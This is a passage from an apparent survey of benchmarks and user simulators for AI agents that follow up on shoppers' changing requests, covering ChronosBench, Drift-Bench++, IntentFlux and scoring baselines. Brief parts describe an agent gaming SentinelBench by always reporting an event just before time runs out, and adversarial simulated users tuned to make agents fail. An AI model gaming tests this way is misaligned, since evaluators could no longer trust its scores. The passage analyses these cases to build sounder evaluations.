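The following invented changes would each make the washing-machine buyer's old reminder fail in a different way:

| Change | Example | What an agent with the old reminder does |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | She also wants a quick-wash programme | Recommends machines without one |
| Relax a condition | Her limit rises from 2,500 to 3,000 yuan | Ignores machines between the two prices |
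| Replace a condition | She wants a white machine instead of a black one | Recommends black machines and ignores white ones |
| Withdraw a condition | She no longer needs a two-year warranty | Ignores machines with a shorter warranty |
| Switch to another task | She wants a dryer instead | Keeps writing about washing machines |

If the final snapshots distinguish the old conditions from the new ones, the negative branch shows whether the agent sends unwanted messages after the user adds a condition, and the positive branch shows whether it wrongly stays silent after the user relaxes or withdraws one. The camera buyer adds two conditions and relaxes a third, so her case needs both branches.

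Benchmarks classify these changes differently. In Zhang and colleagues' Drift-Bench++, a refinement adds a condition, a relaxation removes one, a substitution changes a value, and a pivot moves to another task. Raising a price limit therefore counts as a substitution rather than a relaxation, even though it makes the request easier to meet.

Changes also differ in what triggers them. The author can schedule a change for a particular point in the conversation, or tie it to an outcome, such as a suitable follow-up in ChronosBench. A change can also arise from the interaction itself, for example when the agent's question makes the user reconsider. Zhang and colleagues compared Drift-Bench++ with 13 other benchmarks of changing intentions and classified nine of those 13 as using schedules and four as using outcomes.

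The user may or may not announce the change. An announced change tests whether the agent updates its notes correctly. If the user doesn't announce it, the agent first has to notice that its notes are out of date, usually because she refuses something she should have liked.

### One announced change in ChronosBench

Each complex ChronosBench case has one change in what the user wants, and Shi and colleagues prompt the simulated user not to reveal it until a follow-up meets all her original conditions. She then thanks the agent and states her new requirements. If the first follow-up doesn't meet the original conditions, she expresses disappointment and never mentions the change. Most of the need stays the same, so a user who wants a chair still wants one, but with extra features.

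The user replies to the follow-up immediately, so the products on sale have not changed and the agent should set a new reminder straight away. Shi and colleagues consider another catalogue search redundant but do not treat it as an error.

Changing what the user wants partway through is a good test of whether an agent replaces an old reminder. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash often closed the task or fell silent instead, which helps explain why every commercial model did worse on complex cases than on simple ones. Closing the task is an understandable mistake, because the camera buyer begins her reply by saying the set "sounds like it could be a great fit".

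Agents can also fail complex cases for reasons unrelated to the user's change of intention. An agent that gets the first reminder wrong fails before the user changes her mind, and Gemini 3 Pro failed mainly because its replies broke the required format.

The rule leaves out changes that happen while the agent is watching the market. The camera buyer's wife and neighbour could have made their suggestions at any time during the nine days, but in the script the original request stays fully valid until the agent writes. The user also never changes her mind twice, changes it gradually or keeps a change to herself. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real intentions might drift continuously over a much longer period and involve conflicting conditions.

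The simulator can also make the change too easy to follow. The prompt allows the user to mention it only once, but the camera buyer repeats all of it after the agent sets the second reminder. An agent that had missed a requirement would get another chance to record it.

### A sequence of goals

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated user an ordered list of goals. A bank customer might start by proving her identity, move on to her recent transactions and end by disputing one of them. The benchmark has 315 such tasks: 50 in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 in retail. The user moves to the next goal after four turns on the current one, after a helpful step towards a solution, or when the agent asks whether she needs anything else. She often announces the move.

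The benchmark has four measures:

- **Task success rate** is a weighted average of three scores: 45% for taking the right actions, 30% for complying with the required behaviour and 25% for communication.
- **Tool use efficiency** gives a weight of 60% to the share of tool calls that run successfully and 40% to the share with valid parameters.
- **Tool-call redundancy** is the share of calls that repeat an identical call within three turns or exceed a limit of two calls to the same function.
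- **Goal-shift recovery time** counts the turns from the user's change of goal until the agent acknowledges it, makes a relevant tool call and achieves the new goal.

Suppose the user changes goals at turn 10. If the agent acknowledges the change at turn 12, calls a relevant tool at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, its recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. An agent counts as "recovered" if it acknowledges the change and does not transfer the user to a human, even if it never achieves the new goal.

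The newly written airline and retail tasks show why recovery and success need separate scores:

| Tasks and model | Recovery | Task success | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% | 13.5% |
| Airline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% | 24.1% |
| Airline, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% | 14.5% |
| Retail, GPT-4o | 88.0% | 50.7% | 89.1% |
| Retail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.5% | 79.6% | 65.4% |
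| Retail, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 51.3% | 66.5% |

GPT-4o acknowledged more of the airline customers' changes than Claude did but completed the tasks less well. These models are old, but a follow-up agent being tested could also easily acknowledge a change without acting on it. For example, it could reply "Of course, I'll look for one with two-way audio" and leave the reminder as it was.

Many of the goal changes in AgentChangeBench are just the next step of a visit. A customer who checks her transactions and then disputes one hasn't changed her mind, and everything she said earlier still holds. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether the agent follows the user to a new task, and is weaker evidence of whether it drops conditions that no longer apply.

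### Dialogues built backwards from a known answer

A changed request needs a new correct answer, which can take a lot of work to produce for every dialogue. Tack and colleagues avoid this by taking an existing problem with a known answer, such as a maths exercise, and making it the user's final request. A language model then invents what the user might have wanted before. For example, the user can first ask about New York if the original problem involves Brooklyn, or ask the agent to find a restaurant if the original task is to book one. The final request matches the original problem, so the original answer still applies.

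A program schedules the changes under a few rules. For instance, an invented value must appear before the real one replaces it, and the user can switch tasks only after she has fully specified the current one. Each message contains only new information and opens with a phrase such as "Wait, I forgot to mention".

The researchers used 200 maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 web-research questions and 50 software repairs. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy. Each kind of change occurs twice in a dialogue, so the last row has six changes:

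| Dialogue | Maths | Database | Web research | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Conditions revealed gradually | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Conditions revised | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

The three middle rows have the same number of user messages, so the number of turns doesn't explain the differences between them. Revising conditions lowered scores little or not at all in every domain. Task switches were the hardest kind of change in maths and database work, while gradual disclosure was the hardest in web research. The apparent gain from revising conditions in software repair amounts to two repairs out of only 50, each worth two points.

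GPT-5.1 could usually identify what the user wanted. When asked to state the user's current intention after each turn of the maths dialogues, it was right 96% of the time if the user had revised the request twice and 82% if she had switched tasks twice. But having the correct request did not always prevent a loss of accuracy. In database dialogues with task switches, a correct restatement of the request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when given the complete request.

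Some of the lowest scores come from the limit of 100 tool calls per turn. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software repairs with six changes. GPT-5.1 and several other agents easily used up their calls, mostly on searching the code, so these zeros are weak evidence of whether the models understood the changes.

The method suits follow-up agents because it guarantees a known final answer, but Tack and colleagues score only the last turn. A follow-up agent can do harm earlier by sending a message about something the user no longer wants, so testing it requires a correct answer for every update.

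### More outdated information

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, vary how much outdated information a dialogue contains. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, also starts from tasks with a reliable grader, including programming, maths, database queries and summaries. It represents the user's request as a set of goals *G* and defines three edits:

$$\text{Add}(g):\; G_{t+1} = G_t \cup \{g\}$$

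$$\text{Delete}(g):\; G_{t+1} = G_t \setminus \{g\}$$

$$\text{Replace}(g, g'):\; G_{t+1} = (G_t \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$$

Outdated information is either a "variant", a value that the user later replaces, such as a different programming language, or a "decoy", a condition that she later withdraws. To exclude harmless decoys, the researchers keep one only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. In a shopping scenario, comparing each snapshot with both the old and the new conditions serves the same purpose.

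On 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score fell from 0.476 in the easy version to 0.419 in the medium one and 0.384 in the hard one. The average dialogue contained about one variant and 0.6 decoys in the easy version, and 2.2 variants and 2.5 decoys in the hard one. It also grew from 13 turns to 37, so the decline alone can't show that outdated information caused the lower scores.

On a smaller set of 125 tasks, eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, completely solved between 57.6% and 64.0% of the tasks when they received the final request directly. In the hard dialogues, they solved between 18.4% and 26.4%.

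To separate the effect of changing the request from the effect of dialogue length, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message and then added neutral messages confirming that nothing had changed. These dialogues had the same number of turns as the dialogues with changes, and their messages were of similar length.

| Version of the 125 tasks | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Final request in a single message | 0.778 |
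| Equally long dialogue without changes | 0.734 |
| Dialogue with changes | 0.469 |

The extra turns account for only 0.044 of the total loss of 0.309, which is the strongest evidence in the paper that changes cause trouble beyond making the conversation longer. The 21 maths problems are an exception. Their score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in the long dialogue without changes and was no lower with changes, because the model committed to an answer too early.

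The control also gives the agent every requirement at the start, whereas in a changing dialogue the agent learns them gradually. The remaining loss of 0.265 therefore combines the effects of gradual disclosure and outdated information. Another control, in which the user reveals true conditions gradually and never changes them, would separate the two effects.

How the user ends the dialogue also affects the agent's score. In a live environment with tools, Qwen scored 0.697 when it got the final request all at once and 0.594 when the request changed during a dialogue. The score rose to 0.720 when the simulated user restated everything she wanted at the end. The camera buyer may help the agent in the same way by repeating her new conditions.

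Zhang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with StateForge, which adds a list of current requirements to Qwen's input. After each message, a separate model updates the list, deleting outdated conditions and any conclusions drawn from them. In another medium-difficulty test on the 125 tasks, StateForge raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467. With a perfectly correct list, the score was 0.549. Ordinary summaries of the conversation gave scores of 0.354 and 0.392, possibly because a summary can keep both the old and new values.

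StateForge's special format may be unnecessary. In a rerun, StateForge scored 0.428 and a plain recap with the same computing budget scored 0.441, a difference well within the margin of error. ChronosBench already makes the agent write its current record of the task, including the conditions, in every reply, so its scores may be higher than the same models would get without such a record.

### Silent changes in Drift-Bench++

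ChronosBench uses one change in what the user wants, written in advance. Zhang and colleagues' Drift-Bench++ prepares several possible changes for each request and lets the conversation influence which one happens.

The possible changes form a graph. Each node is a complete request that a program has executed in the simulated environment to find its correct answer, and each link is a change of mind. The user looking for black wide-leg jeans could add faux fur, drop the size, switch from black to grey, or move to a different jeans task. In the web shop, each starting request has eight alternatives, two of each kind. The researchers discard any starting request without all eight, which is one reason 500 shopping tasks yielded only 257 graphs.

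At least one alternative must change the correct answer, but some may leave it unchanged. If every alternative changed it, an agent could learn to assume that any change makes its previous choice wrong. Counting the valid products is not a reliable way to tell whether the answer has changed. Dropping the jeans size, for example, leaves 14 valid purchases, the same number as before, but they are different purchases.

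The user's next intention depends on her current one, her remaining patience and the agent's question, if there is one:

$$I_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid I_t,\, b_t,\, q_t)$$

The symbol ∼ means that the program draws $I_{t+1}$ at random from the distribution *P*. There are two ways for a change to occur.

The simulated user may change what she wants as her patience falls. Each decision-making style has one or two thresholds, given as shares of the user's starting patience. When her patience reaches a threshold, there is a 60% chance of a change. The program first chooses the kind of change, with probabilities of 25% for an addition, 25% for a removal, 30% for a new value and 20% for a different task. It then picks one of the available alternatives of that kind at random. If she wants black jeans and grey is one of two possible new values, the chance that she switches to grey at a given threshold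 is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9%. Choosing the kind first keeps task switches from dominating, since almost any two tasks can be linked.

If the agent's question touches on a condition that could change, the user may reconsider, with the probability set for her decision-making style. The agent cannot steer her to a particular alternative, and a question never makes her abandon the whole task. In one example, a shopper wants 22-inch hair extensions made of natural hair. The agent asks what she means by "natural" and how much she can spend. She answers truthfully. The question then prompts her to add a requirement for quality materials, which she does not mention.

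Reaching a threshold does not always mean the user has become impatient. The rational user, on whom the main results are based, has a single threshold at 100% of her patience, so she can change her mind as soon as the agent asks its first question or makes its first offer. Only users with the dependent style must lose some patience first, because their thresholds are at 66% and 33%.

Both mechanisms draw on the same pool of opportunities. When a question triggers a change, it uses up the opportunity that would have come last, so an agent that asks many questions can't cause more changes than the user's style allows. Zhang and colleagues say this prevents such agents from being systematically exposed to more changes, but it limits only the maximum. A rational user changes her mind in 60% of cases if the agent makes an offer straight away. If the agent first asks a relevant question, she reconsiders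 in 20% of cases, and the scheduled change still has a 60% chance in the rest, for a total of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. Agents that ask questions are therefore at a slight disadvantage under this rule.

The order of events makes silent changes hard to avoid. The user answers a question according to her current wishes and may change them immediately afterwards. All pending changes take effect before she judges an offer, so an agent can make an offer that matches everything she has said and still get a refusal. The test can fairly measure whether the agent then asks again or keeps pursuing the old request.

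To measure the effect of changes, the researchers ran the same cases with and without them, using DeepSeek V4 Pro and the rational user. One agent never asks questions. Another asks freely when it is unsure. The third keeps an updated record of the conditions, checks its offers against them and saves lessons from earlier tasks. Each cell shows average task success without changes, then with them:

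| Agent | Web shop | Retail help desk | Airline help desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 61.6% → 52.5% | 73.4% → 49.9% | 56.9% → 46.6% |
| Asks freely | 62.5% → 54.8% | 86.9% → 67.6% | 62.5% → 55.3% |
| Keeps a record, checks and learns | 62.7% → 58.0% | 86.4% → 71.4% | 63.1% → 59.5% |

When the user's request changed, the agent with the record lost the least performance in all three environments, but it had almost no advantage over free questioning when nothing changed. This suggests that its record, checks and lessons help mainly when requests change, though the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The airline differences are uncertain because results there varied by several points between runs.

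When an agent failed after a change, the researchers checked its final answer against the user's previous request. In the retail help desk, 66% to 74% of the failed answers would have been correct before the change, so most were out of date. The figure was less than 10% in the web shop, where most failed answers would have been wrong either way. The same check would work for follow-up agents if the test author keeps the user's conditions from before and after every update.

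### Comparing changed cases with the right controls

A case where the user's intention changes usually takes more turns, reminders and updates than a case where it doesn't. ChronosBench's complex cases also have an extra round of waiting and follow-up, so the drop in performance from simple to complex cases can't be attributed to the change alone.

Comparing conversations in which a change happened to occur with those in which it did not can also mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways when the trigger depends on the interaction. In Drift-Bench++'s retail help desk, the third agent succeeded with 78.3% of dependent users overall but only 33.6% of those whose correct answer changed. This gap may be partly because scheduled changes for these users occur only after the agent has used up a third of the user's patience, when the conversation is often already going badly. Running every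 case with the mechanism on and then off avoids this problem.

For the security cameras, an author could write four versions. The results are invented:

| Version | What the user does | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Final request at once | States the $400 limit, cloud storage, two-way audio and smart detection in her first message | 90 |
| Same length, no change | After the first follow-up, says that the set has sold out and asks the agent to keep looking for the same thing | 84 |
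| Gradual disclosure | Has the final conditions throughout, but mentions the audio and smart detection only after the first follow-up | 82 |
| Change of mind | Starts with the $300 limit and changes her conditions after the first follow-up | 60 |

In the version without a change, the final snapshot needs to include a suitable set for less than $300, because the original final snapshot has none. The other details, including the number of updates, should stay as similar as possible.

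In this example, the agent succeeds 30 fewer times when the user changes their mind than when the user gives the final request at the start. The extra round of waiting accounts for about six of the lost successes, and late disclosure for another two. The remaining 22 probably come from the agent using the outdated $300 limit, which the author can confirm by reading its second reminder. If the version without a change had also scored 60, the agent's problem would have been with setting any second reminder.

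## Writing the simulator prompt and enforcing the script

A scripted change of mind works only if the language model playing the user announces it at the right moment. ChronosBench relies on a long prompt for this. Other benchmarks either use code to decide what the user does, leaving only the wording to the model, or check each message before the agent receives it.

### The ChronosBench prompt

Shi and colleagues give GPT-4.1 five inputs whenever it writes a message for the user: her profile, her initial query, her rejection reason, her intention shift and the conversation so far. Only the conversation changes during a run. The prompt then sets a rule for each situation:

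| Situation | What the user should do |
|---|---|
| The conversation is just starting | State the need with only some of the details |
| The first offers break a condition | Refuse politely and state her conditions |
| The agent sets a reminder | Say that she will wait, perhaps with thanks, and nothing else |
| The agent offers to explain the options in detail | Agree |
| The first follow-up meets her original conditions | Acknowledge the help, then state her changed needs |
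| The first follow-up breaks a condition | Refuse or express disappointment, without mentioning the change |
| A later follow-up meets her changed needs | Accept and express satisfaction |

The prompt also prohibits formatting symbols, invented details that contradict the scenario, and closing questions such as how to buy the product.

Some of these rules can apply at the same time. In the security-camera dialogue, the agent ends its first follow-up by offering more details. One rule requires the buyer to agree, and another requires her to announce her new needs. She announces them and ignores the offer, as the test requires, but the prompt doesn't give the second rule priority.

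To determine which situation applies, GPT-4.1 also has to recognise a follow-up, compare the product with every condition, and track whether an earlier follow-up was suitable. A program could do part of this more reliably because the agent labels each of its actions.

A bigger weakness is that the prompt contains the future change from the first turn. The model playing the camera buyer has the two extra features and the $400 limit before she has seen any products. Shi and colleagues tell the model not to mention the change early, say twice that it need not do so after an unsuitable follow-up, and end with three instructions against repeating the change. They probably repeated the rule because the model kept breaking it.

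### A published failure

The camera buyer breaks the rule by repeating her changed needs after the second reminder, when she should only thank the agent and wait. She also thanks the agent for telling her about the discounted set and asks if it has anything with the new features, although its previous message answered that question. Her message reads like a rewording of her reply to the follow-up, so GPT-4.1 seems to have lost track of the stage of the conversation.

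The agent replies that it will keep an eye out, in the same words it used after the first reminder, and takes no action. This is a training dialogue, so it gives the model an example where the user lists requirements and the correct response is to take no action. That's harmless here because the requirements are already in the reminder, but it would teach a bad habit if the user had added a new requirement.

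The flight-booking dialogue contains a milder version of the same mistake. After the second reminder, the traveller repeats the new date, the midday departure and the second passenger. Two dialogues are too few to show how often the simulator fails, but Shi and colleagues chose to print these two as their complex examples.

### Why the quality check could miss it

Each message was supposed to pass a quality check before it entered the conversation. GPT-4.1, with a different prompt, gives up to 20 points for each of five criteria: consistency with the profile, clarity of intention, handling of the intention shift, naturalness, and logical fit with the agent's last message. The pass mark is 75 out of 100.

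Two criteria can default to 12 points: clarity, when a message doesn't need to add anything about the user's needs, and the shift criterion, before the change. When the buyer thanks the agent for the first reminder, both defaults can apply, and her message then needs 51 of the remaining 60 points to reach 75. By the time she repeats her new needs, the shift default no longer applies. If clarity still gets 12, the message needs 63 of the other 80.

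Under the shift criterion, the simulated user should focus on her changed needs in later messages, but the simulator's prompt forbids her to mention them again after a reminder. The checker may therefore have rewarded her for breaking the prompt's rule. An absolute veto applies when the user presents the change again after the agent has finally met her needs, but this repetition came earlier, so the veto did not apply.

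The checker also receives only the profile, the conversation and the new message, not the rejection reason or the scripted change. If the buyer had raised her limit to $450 instead of the scripted $400, the checker could not have compared the figure with the script. Because the points are added together, a message with full marks on four criteria passes with 80 even if it makes no sense as a reply to the agent.

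Shi and colleagues describe this check as part of generating the dialogues. For the evaluation, they mention GPT-4.1 as the simulated user and scripts that score the agent, but no check on the user's messages. Some failures they attribute to agents could therefore be caused by the simulator.

### Letting code make the decision

Proactivity-Gym, by Oh and colleagues, uses code to decide whether the user approves, declines or defers a request. The agent must send an explicit list of proposed actions with its message. A state machine, a program that tracks the situation and applies fixed rules, then bases the decision on those actions, the simulated time, the user's profile, her earlier decisions and her current trust in the agent. It doesn't permit actions it doesn't recognise. While the user is asleep, she receives no messages and makes no decisions.

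After the decision is recorded, Qwen 3.8-27B writes the reply using that decision and a description of the user's speaking style. Suppose the user approves a monitor and a cable, but the model wrongly adds "and get the extended warranty too". The environment checks permissions against the recorded decision, so the agent still can't buy the warranty. But the sentence could mislead the agent into trying, so the developer has to check the wording as well as the permissions.

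Zhang and colleagues give code even more control in Drift-Bench++, where a state machine also evaluates every offer and determines what the user reveals and when she changes her mind. The language model only matches questions to conditions and writes the replies. A separate check counts a condition as disclosed only if the finished message contains its value, so a price limit that the model accidentally leaves out is not recorded as disclosed.

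The simulator also controls randomness by giving each case four separate streams of random numbers: one for general behaviour, one for each of the two triggers for a change of mind, and one for the choice of a new intention. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, because an agent that asks an extra question doesn't alter the later draws just by using up a random number.

Matching questions to conditions is the remaining weak point. If the model fails to recognise a question about the budget, the simulated user says she is confused and still loses patience, which counts against the agent even though the simulator made the mistake.

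The camera scenario could work in the same way. In this sketch, code chooses the row and passes only the last two columns to the language model:

| What has just happened | What the user does | New facts she may state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Opens the conversation | Wireless set, easy installation, good night vision |
| The agent offers unsuitable sets | Refuses | $300 limit, 30 days of cloud storage |
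| The agent sets the first reminder | Agrees to wait | None |
| The agent offers the $295 set | Changes her mind | Two-way audio, smart detection, $400 limit |
| The agent sets the second reminder | Agrees to wait | None |
| The agent offers the $399 set | Accepts | None |

A full version would also need rows for questions and unsuitable follow-ups. The agent should name the set it is offering in a separate field so that the program can identify it.

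A developer who prefers ChronosBench's single prompt can still leave the user's change of intention out of the prompt until it is due. Shi and colleagues didn't test this, but Wu and colleagues use the same method to keep task facts out of the user's first message. Once the simulated user has announced the change, the program can replace the old conditions with the new ones and remove the instruction to announce them.

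Withholding the change from the model can lead it to contradict the change beforehand, for example by saying that the buyer would never use two-way audio. It also doesn't prevent the later repetition, because her announcement remains in the conversation history. To prevent that, the program has to specify that she only agrees to wait, and reject any draft that mentions the new features.

### Control and variety

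*Towards Fast Domain Adaptation and Fine-Grained User Simulation* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues against fixed prompts and fixed lists of actions, because experts have to rewrite them for each new domain and a fixed list leaves out people's unexpected actions. Its simulator, AdaptSim, has the language model generate the user's next action from the context.

That freedom helps when searching for unexpected failures, but it can invalidate an answer key. If the camera buyer spontaneously decides that local storage is acceptable after all, the agent should contact her about sets that are marked wrong in the key. In a scored test of follow-up agents, code should therefore control her decisions and conditions, and the model can vary the rest.

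The simulated user's messages can still be hard to interpret. In an example by Li and colleagues, a user who wants steak types "stack", and the restaurant recommender suggests Joe's Snack Bar. The typing error doesn't change what the user wants or which answer is correct. An error in a price limit would be different, because the agent couldn't know that the number was wrong.

A third design splits the work between several calls to a language model. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses one call to track whether the user has attempted, completed or failed each part of her goal. A second call plans the next message, including its content, tone and any deliberate mistake. A third writes the message from the plan alone, without the conversation history.

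The writer in this design has no earlier announcement to copy, so it would be less likely to make the camera buyer's mistake, unless the planner's instructions called for it. The messages may connect less smoothly as a result. The design also gives less certainty than a state machine, because a model still decides which parts of the goal are complete.

### Checking messages and finished conversations

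Even with good instructions, small error rates add up over a conversation. If a simulator gets 99% of its messages right and its errors are independent, about 10% of its ten-message conversations will contain at least one mistake.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBench*, check every message in a benchmark of 1,590 tasks about first-person videos. One model call drafts the user's reply, and a second applies four yes-or-no tests:

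- The user remains a customer and doesn't start acting as the assistant.
- She keeps to her instructions and adds no conditions.
- She resists persuasion and misleading suggestions.
- She corrects contradictions and brings the conversation back to her task.

If a draft fails, the first model rewrites it using the checker's comments. A third call keeps a summary of what the user has already completed. A conversation fails the final assessment if it contains even one bad message. This system raised the share of faultless conversations from 89.4% to 97.7% with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the user, and from 94.0% to 96.8% with GPT-5.6-luna. The final assessment uses the same four criteria as the rewriting, so the gain shows that the simulated user meets those criteria more often, not that people would find the user more believable.

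The eight agents ranked in the same order with both user models, although their scores differed by up to 3.7 percentage points. In PARE, where the model playing the user was much less constrained, swapping that model changed the ranking. This fits the idea that a tighter script makes results depend less on the simulator, but the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

The contradiction check can also make the test easier. If the user asks for a sweet wine and the agent says it has found a bitter one, the user points out the error. Liu and colleagues found that such corrections sometimes helped models do better in conversation than when given the whole task at once. In a follow-up test, the buyer might hear the agent confirm a $300 limit and correct it to $400. Real customers would probably do the same, but the test's author should record both versions of the reminder, because the corrected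 version no longer shows whether the agent understood the buyer the first time.

Sharma and colleagues check conversations after they finish. A model judges whether the user was natural, self-consistent, willing to move the task forward, not too repetitive and focused on her goal. It also checks whether she gave the agent all the information it needed. If a conversation fails any of these tests, the researchers replace it with a new attempt, up to 15 retries per task.

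The information test compares the conversation with the script, which ChronosBench's checker can't do. However, it doesn't suit every scenario. If the washing-machine buyer reveals her budget only when the agent asks, and the agent never asks, the missing budget is the agent's failure. The test should then check whether she revealed everything the script required in that conversation.

Two people judged 100 of the conversations to test the model's verdicts. On overall validity, their agreement with the model was 0.68 and 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was 0.84. The information test was much less reliable, with kappas of 0.34 and 0.74 against the model and 0.53 between the two people. The model tended to reject conversations that the two people considered complete. Sharma and colleagues regard this as the safer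 error because it keeps faulty conversations out of the results.

Discarding conversations can still bias a comparison. A confusing agent may cause the user to repeat herself, which may invalidate the conversation and remove one of the agent's failures from the record. The discard rate can also be high. In a retail test with GPT-5.4 nano as the agent, 14% of first attempts were invalid with an ordinary user and 54% with a hand-designed emotional user. A developer should report this rate for each agent and read some of the discarded conversations.

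### Tuning the prompt automatically

A program can also improve the simulator's prompt by trying different versions. The result depends on what the program rewards.

*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* tunes the simulator prompt towards statistics from human behaviour, such as how varied people's comments are. In each of three rounds, the simulator writes responses for 100 users, a language model criticises them, and the program revises the prompt. The method penalises too much variety as well as too little, so random answers don't score well. However, the human statistics come from only ten Amazon users. The program can also edit the description of the user, which may explain how Ms Garcia acquired tastes that weren't in her profile. In a scripted test, the conditions should be in a part of the prompt that the program can't change.

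AdaptSim requires no human statistics. It generates a stretch of conversation with a recommender from each of two candidate prompts, and a model or a person picks the better one. Comparing whole stretches can reveal contradictions that wouldn't show in a single reply. But a judge who prefers coherent conversations may also favour simulated users who are unusually clear and cooperative.

Sharma and colleagues search for users who make the agent fail. Their program scores each conversation as

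$$R = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta(1-C)$$

Here $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completes part *j* of the task and 0 otherwise, and *C* is 1 if the conversation is valid and 0 otherwise. With the paper's *β* of 5, a valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, and an invalid one scores −5 or less. The program therefore gains nothing by making the user incoherent, provided the judge detects this. The program keeps the best prompts, has a language model write variations of them, and uses up to 20 conversations per task.

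The share of retail tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash could be expected to complete four times out of four fell from 32.0% to 10.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 29.6% to 11.2%. One frequent tactic was to hold back a condition or a later goal until a certain stage of the conversation, much as ChronosBench's script does.

The prompts that hurt Gemini had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Tuning a separate simulated user against each agent is therefore a good way to find that agent's weaknesses, but a poor way to rank agents, because each faces a different user. For a ranking, the developer should tune one prompt on separate scenarios, rewarding the share of messages that follow the script, and use it for every agent.

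### Auditing a simulator before use

The following checks use fixed agent messages, so a wrong reply can only come from the simulator:

1. List every stage of the scenario and every kind of message the agent might send there. Exactly one rule should apply to each combination.
2. Print the full prompt for each stage and look for facts that the user shouldn't reveal yet.
3. Try to draw out the change early. Before it is due, the agent could ask, "Is there anything else you might want later?"
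4. Repeat the near-miss offers used to test refusals, but have the agent describe each one as a perfect match. The user should still refuse.
5. After the change, send a reminder with the correct new conditions and another with the old price limit. The user should simply wait in the first case and follow the author's rule on corrections in the second.
6. Use a program to compare every price, date and feature she mentions with the script.
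7. Have two people judge a sample of messages that passed the automatic check and a sample that failed, without knowing which is which.
8. Repeat each important situation at least 60 times. Twenty runs without a mistake are still compatible with an error rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence, while 60 bring the limit down to 5%.
9. Keep the same checks running during the actual test, and save the prompt, the model version and the random seeds with the results.

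## Scoring what the agent does

Even when a simulated user keeps to its script, the developer still has to turn the log of everything the agent wrote and did into a score. ChronosBench's main score is the task completion rate, the share of cases that end as scripted.

In the positive branch, the agent must choose COMPLETE_TASK and record the task's status as COMPLETED, but only after the user has said that the offer meets her needs. An agent fails if it offers the camera buyer the right $399 set but closes the task without waiting for her answer. In the negative branch, the agent must choose KEEP_SILENT when the last snapshot arrives and leave the status at IN_PROGRESS, because it is still watching the market. If the agent chooses KEEP_SILENT any earlier, the run ends as a failure.

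Shi and colleagues also score the individual replies. Action accuracy falls if, for example, the agent searches the catalogue twice in quick succession. Status accuracy falls if it still lists a task as PENDING after setting a reminder. None of the main errors they list is a mismatch between the conditions the agent has recorded and the user's actual conditions. The agent writes its recorded conditions into every reply, so a developer could easily add this comparison. It would catch an agent that keeps an outdated price limit but passes because the final products happen to fit the user's current one.

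### What an agent can score without judging anything

The two branches count equally, so an agent that always writes to the user, or never does, can't score above 50% overall. In simple cases, writing at random does no better. An agent that writes with probability *p* passes a share *p* of the positive cases and 1 − *p* of the negative ones, which averages 50% for any *p*.

Complex cases have two updates, and the first always calls for a message. The coin-tossing agent now passes *p*² of the positive cases and *p*(1 − *p*) of the negative ones, for an average of *p*/2. The table assumes that each agent handles the rest of the conversation perfectly:

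| Policy | Simple cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes | 50% | 50% |
| Never writes | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a fair coin at each update | 50% | 25% |

These baselines depend on the mix of cases, so every test needs its own. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) has agents watch simulated websites for up to ten minutes, for example until a share price reaches $500. In 38 of the 100 tasks the agent only has to report the event, and in 42 it also has to do something on the site. In the other 20 the event never happens. The researchers added those 20 because an agent could otherwise cheat by always reporting an event just before time runs out. Such an agent would still pass the 38 reporting tasks, and an agent that never reports anything would pass 20. GPT-4o passed 46 tasks with one set of tools, but 20 of those were the tasks in which the event never happens.

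The problem is worse in tests that copy the proportions of daily life, where nearly every moment calls for silence. *Why2Speak* (2026) therefore uses macro-F1, which gives intervening and staying silent equal weight. For each of the two choices, it computes

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and averages the results. Precision is the share of the agent's uses of that choice that were right, and recall is the share of the moments calling for it in which the agent made it. Suppose 95 of 100 updates call for silence. An agent that never writes is right 95% of the time, but its *F*₁ is 0.97 for silence and 0 for writing, so its macro-F1 is only 0.49.

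*Why2Speak* also reports a false-intervention rate (how often the agent speaks when it should be silent) and a missed-intervention rate (how often it is silent when it should speak). These two rates are more useful for a follow-up agent than any average, because a shop may care far more about one error than the other.

### The results and their margin of error

Shi and colleagues tested four commercial models and several open ones, some of which they had trained on ChronosBench's own training dialogues. The figures are percentages:

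| Model | Simple, overall | Complex, positive | Complex, negative | Complex, overall | Complex, action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.15 | 62.96 | 81.48 | 72.22 | 91.41 |
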